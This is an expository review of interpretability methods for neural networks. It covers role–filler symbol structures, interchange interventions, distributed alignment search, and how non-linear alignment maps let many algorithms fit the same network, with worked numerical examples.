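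| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Change of tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

Arithmetic stayed below the baseline with the penalty, and was the only task that did not clearly beat the baseline in the final tests. GPT-OSS may treat some combinations of number and position as units, which could explain this. The test may also have been too hard, since it removed three of the ten digits from each position, whereas the noun lists lost only 20 of 300 nouns per position. At the full stops, the penalty raised accuracy on inputs with five unseen pairs from 0 per cent to between 86 and 90 per cent in the three language models used to set it.

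The missing pairs were new only to the formula, so these results do not show that a network can itself handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite Kim and Linzen (2020), in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A network may develop consistent vectors only for combinations that occurred in its training. In a plain lookup table of word vectors, for instance, training might arrange "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" in a regular pattern, but it would not move the vector for "queen" into place if that word never occurred in the training text.

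### Several structures for one network

McCoy and colleagues argue that a good fit is meaningful because the formula can easily fail. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors must satisfy

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z),

because the contributions of Q and S cancel. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would violate this equation. Bidirectional roles are less restrictive, since a letter's role also depends on the length of the list, but they are still far from a lookup table. There are 21 roles and 26 letters, so the formula must build the vectors for about 309 million six-letter lists from at most 546 pair contributions and a constant.

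Extra roles do not guarantee a better fit either. The 729 Wickelroles always did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles. Part of the reason could be that Wickelroles cannot distinguish some lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA. But such ambiguity can't explain the result for the noun lists, where a scheme with 301 roles did substantially worse than 12 bidirectional roles. In that scheme, each noun's role is the noun before it, which is enough to identify every list.

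The formula can therefore rule out many structures, but more than one may remain, because a scheme with finer positions than the network uses can fit just as well. If a network used only left-to-right positions, for example, the bidirectional formula could give "first of three", "first of four" and "first of five" the same vector and fit perfectly. Its success with all twelve letter networks is therefore not evidence that any of them tracks positions from both ends. To find the simplest scheme that works, researchers could merge roles until the accuracy falls. McCoy and colleagues did not do this, because they wanted to know whether any structure of this kind fits, not which one the network uses. The same caution applies to their work on GPT-OSS, where they assumed the same pairs at every layer, although each layer may hold only some of them.

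Even when the pairs are fixed, the names and numbers attached to them can vary. In sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so a role called "subject" and one called "second word" give the same formula. We could also double every filler vector and halve W without changing any result. The formula doesn't identify the method of binding either. The other major proposals for storing symbol structures in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are special cases of it, so a network that used any of them would also fit the formula.

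The experimenters also supply the symbols. McCoy and colleagues designed the arithmetic roles from their own knowledge of which details matter in arithmetic. One role, for example, is the second digit, negated, in an expression that so far contains only a plus sign. An earlier version of the method let the program learn its own roles, but they chose the roles by hand to separate how a network represents structure from what it represents. They cite a companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), as evidence that role–filler structure can explain the success of several other interpretability methods. If so, their success is compatible with this structure but doesn't establish which roles a network uses.

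The formula also describes vectors without explaining how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a feather without studying how it grows. They have not shown that the symbols at one layer or token are enough to predict those at the next, so we don't yet know whether the formula passes the closure test.

### Two explanations for the errors

McCoy and colleagues take the 90.3 per cent success rate of the edits in GPT-OSS as support for limitivism, because it suggests that the model uses something like these symbols but doesn't treat them exactly as a symbol system would. But a network with exact symbols would produce similar errors if the experimenters had chosen slightly wrong roles. McCoy and colleagues allow for this possibility in the sorting networks, and it applies equally to GPT-OSS. Trying better roles could help distinguish the two explanations,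 since errors caused by the wrong roles should disappear.

The tasks may also make networks look more symbolic than they usually are. A short conventional program could do all of them perfectly, whereas ordinary language also depends on statistical and partly regular patterns. Tensor product representations could describe some of these patterns, because a role can hold a weighted blend of fillers, such as 70 per cent "Monday" and 30 per cent "Tuesday", but McCoy and colleagues tested only fillers that were fully present or fully absent.

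## Can interventions on a network single out one description?

Interventions can rule out many descriptions of a network, but they rarely leave only one. The number left depends on how freely investigators may match parts of the network to parts of a description. If they can use any matching, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits almost any network that solves it. Stricter rules exclude the absurd matches but can still leave several sensible ones.

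### Swapping values between runs

An algorithm has variables, such as a running total, and rules for computing them. It is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

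τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i a change to the network and ω(i) the matching change to the algorithm. Run gives all the values that result, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

Most experiments make these changes with interchange interventions, which copy a value from another run of the same network. McCoy and colleagues used a formula to calculate the new contribution when they edited symbol structures in GPT-OSS, but an interchange intervention doesn't require one.

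One hypothesis about a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the hypothesized algorithm, S is 9 for the source input, and putting that 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if some part of the network corresponds to S, copying that part's activity from the source run into the base run should also give 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after these interventions.

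Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = x + y + z and h₂ = x + y − z, and its output is h₁. The hidden vector is (6, 0) for the base and (15, 3) for the source. Copying h₁ from the source gives an output of 15, and copying h₂ leaves it at 6, so neither unit is S. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals x + y, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals z. In these coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Copying the first coordinate gives (9, 3), which converts back to h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6, so the output is 12. The same procedure works for every pair of inputs.

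A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes T = y + z and then adds x. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the hidden vector (6, 0). If we copy T = 11 from the source, the algorithm gives 12 for the first input and 13 for the second. The network starts from the same vector both times, so it must give the same output, whatever we count as T. The interventions therefore rule out this hypothesis.

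Interventions can't single out one description of a network that copies x, y and z into three hidden units and adds all three at the output. Copying the first two units from the source input gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted by the hypothesis that the network first computes S = x + y. Copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as predicted by the hypothesis that it first computes T = y + z. The hypothesis that it adds x and z first would pass as well. All three descriptions have perfect accuracy, although no unit ever holds the sum of just two of the numbers.

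### How a learned map chooses directions

We found the coordinates for S by hand. Distributed alignment search instead finds them by training an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the activation vector h into new coordinates z. Atticus Geiger and others introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes z as a set of separate subspaces, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study.

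In the original method the map is an orthogonal matrix R, which turns or reflects the axes without changing any distances. The investigator chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and calculate z = Rh for both.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source into the base.
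3. Convert the result back with the inverse of R, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust R to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For the network with two hidden units, the correct rotation of the axes is 45 degrees. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also determines how many coordinates a variable needs.

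A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the variable is a basic unit. The paper that introduced the method found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). The representation of entailment consisted of smaller representations of which words were present, but the representation of equality did not break down into representations of the things compared.

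### Why unrestricted maps fit almost anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a matrix. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task has an alignment map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
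- Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some vector that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

An absurd algorithm for adding three digits, x, y and z, shows how the proof works. Its variable P is 1 if x is prime and 0 if not. The algorithm outputs x + y + z if P is correct and 0 if P is wrong. P is always correct in ordinary runs, so the algorithm adds properly. But if we copy P = 1 from a run on (7, 2, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the output is 0, because 1 is not prime and so P is wrong.

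The network that copies its inputs into three units has no test for primes, but we can build a map under which it passes the intervention test. We choose coordinates that each identify the whole input, so (7, 2, 6) becomes (726, 726, 726) and (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123, 123). The first coordinate can stand for P because the whole input determines whether x is prime. Copying it from the first run into the second gives (726, 123, 123). No input produces this mixture, so we can map it back to any vector not already in use. The algorithm requires an output of 0, so we choose a vector whose numbers add up to 0, such as (0.5, −0.5, 0). We then choose a vector for every other mixture in the same way.

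The map now contains both the test for primes and the correct response to every intervention. In the general proof, there are only countably many inputs, so enough real numbers remain to give each vector its own code in every coordinate, and enough unused vectors remain to produce each required output. Putnam had the same freedom in his argument about the rock, because he could choose the rock's cells after it had run. Chalmers replied that each component of a program must have its own physical region, but that requirement doesn't rule out this map, because each variable has its own coordinates.

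For language models, the assumption that different inputs produce different vectors is realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove it for transformers with random initial weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues extend the result to trained ones, though both proofs assume exact arithmetic. The network with two hidden units violates this assumption, which is why no map could make the hypothesis about T hold.

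### Untrained networks that pass

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared a map that leaves the units as they are, an orthogonal matrix, and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space in complicated ways.

One task was to decide, given four short vectors, whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". A network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned this almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithms that start by computing an equality fitted much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones. An investigator could take this as evidence of where the network makes the comparison. With the reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so there was no longer any such evidence. In the best of five attempts, the most complex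 maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every map, about what guessing would give. This algorithm stores a copy of the first vector and does all the comparing afterwards. The theorem covers it too, so Sutter and colleagues suspected that their map was too small. Trained on 1.28 million examples, the map never exceeded 55 per cent accuracy, even on those examples. Trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99 per cent, which suggests that it was memorising them.

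The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched to models of every size, and before any training the match was perfect for all of them. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet a reversible map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

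The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which these networks don't, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the theorem doesn't cover. A random network can't have learned which person receives the mango. It only keeps the sentences distinct and has vectors that lead to each answer, and the map learns to connect the sentences to those vectors.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

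A network can have multiple explanations even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found thousands of explanations in a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. They matched variables to units or groups of units, without rotating the axes.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits that give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, then labelled each unit with a logic gate that agrees with its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started with two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to look for the algorithms' intermediate values in the network. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each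 algorithm.

A single unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its output is a + b, where a and b are binary inputs, so the output can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "a or b" if we draw the border between false and true between 0 and 1, and "a and b" if we draw it between 1 and 2. Both labels agree with the unit's activity on every input, and either can be a step in computing exclusive-or.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks of different widths on various logic gates. Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search left out denser circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks trained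 on several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 have only four combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail on these tasks. A larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s provides some evidence that the problem isn't confined to such tasks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the part they could search, and any circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of them. This count of circuits doesn't show how many different algorithms the whole network could match.

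### Restricting maps to linear ones

Requiring a linear map excludes the lookup table for primes. The requirement assumes that a network stores each variable in its own set of directions, so that rotating the axes is enough to separate it from the others. Geiger and colleagues give some support for this assumption. In a network trained on the equality task, earlier work found no suitable grouping of the original units, but rotating the axes revealed the two comparisons. They also know of no pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But most of the research they cite looked only for linear encodings, so it could easily have missed others.

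Some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences are a counterexample. They store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude along that direction. If the first position has size 1 and the third has size 0.01, a sequence with A in both places has a component of 1.01 in A's direction. No rotation can separate the two A's, because they lie on the same line. An investigator who used only linear maps might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the positions.

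Even a linear match can pick out a direction that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. Suppose a network must output a number s and has three units, h₁ = s, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = s, with the output 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries s to the output. Take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. With s = 1 in the base and s = 3 in the source, copying the source's position along this direction into the base changes the base vector from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 + 1 = 3, as if we had changed s to 3. This works for every pair of base and source, although h₁ does not affect the output and h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs.

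Sutter and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others on such "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention changes behaviour through a parallel pathway. In this example, checking whether the altered vector resembles ordinary ones would expose the problem, since h₂ is never 1 without an intervention. The check would not help with the network that copies x, y and z, because swapping its units produces ordinary vectors. All three orders of addition pass there with linear maps, and so do the mappings that Méloux and colleagues counted.

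### Charging for a complex map

Investigators could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. This assumes that the network's real encoding of a variable is simpler than the accidental ones, by whatever measure of complexity they choose. Results from the largest Pythia model give this assumption some support. Before training, a map needed at least four layers to fit the algorithm almost perfectly. As training went on, one or two layers became sufficient, and by the end even linear maps came close. The model's accuracy rose in a similar way, so the complexity a map needs seems to reflect something the model has learned.

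It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for its complexity. Suppose a linear map scores 90 per cent and an eight-layer map scores 100. A penalty of one point per layer leaves the eight-layer map ahead, 92 to 90, but a penalty of two points puts it behind, 84 to 90. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe may be, and Sutter and colleagues say that it was never resolved. They also find it intuitive that linear maps are the right choice for the Pythia models, but can't justify this formally. Linear maps may also partly learn the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

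Comparing the trained network with an untrained one avoids having to decide how heavily to penalize complex maps. If the same kind of map scores equally well on both, the score is no evidence of anything the network learned. This comparison would have ruled out the eight-layer maps' scores as evidence, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network better than the untrained one. Preferring the simpler algorithm doesn't settle the choice either. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a quite different one.

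### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by arguing that explanations should help predict what a system will do in new circumstances. In the equality task, a child might compare two shapes and two faces. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This requires the representation of "these two are the same" to take the right value for arrows too. Their argument therefore depends on the assumption that a network encodes unfamiliar inputs in the same form as familiar ones.

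They cite a study by Huang and others (2025) as evidence that this can work in language models. The models had to decide whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variants changed irrelevant details, such as replacing Canadian dollars with Turkish lira. The researchers found that locating the relevant variables with only linear maps helped them predict how models would behave on such variants.

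The lookup table for primes fails this requirement, since someone has to add an entry for every new mixture. The learned maps are harder to judge. Sutter and colleagues tested them on held-out examples, so the high scores of untrained networks can't come from memorising individual sentences. But accuracy was low in another experiment, where the test sentences contained only names that the map had not seen in training. Testing on new examples was therefore not enough to reveal that the map failed on new names. How different the inputs should be depends on what the investigator wants to predict. A failure could also mean that the training data were too narrow for the map to find a real variable.

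More than one description can pass even a demanding test. In the network that copies x, y and z, descriptions that add the numbers in different orders all make correct predictions for all numbers, including those no one has tried. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a network changes with further training. Such predictions might distinguish between descriptions that now agree on all inputs, but making them requires knowing how the network learns as well as what it computes.

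### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers question whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations could be equally good.

Geiger and colleagues go further and count even the matches made by unrestricted maps as genuine implementations. They describe a circuit for the equality task that computes the first comparison and the final answer, but never the second comparison. Those two values determine the second comparison, so a translation turns this circuit into one that makes both comparisons. To change the first comparison without affecting the second, we have to replace one of the circuit's rules as well as a value. They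 accept this because it gives complete control in principle and needs no assumption about how the network encodes information. But they don't think every implementation is a good explanation. To predict new behaviour, they expect to need a match that fits how the network itself works.

Being able in principle to control a network through a variable can be of little use, though. To make the adding network output 0 by "changing P", we already had to know which hidden vectors produce 0, and P added nothing to that knowledge.

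Different kinds of control can also require different explanations. Méloux and colleagues report that, in the dispute over interpretability illusions, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate behaviour. In the network with the unused unit, the direction between h₁ and h₂ lets us set the output to any value of s. But if we deleted h₁ and h₂ to remove s from the network, the output would not change, because h₃ would still carry s.
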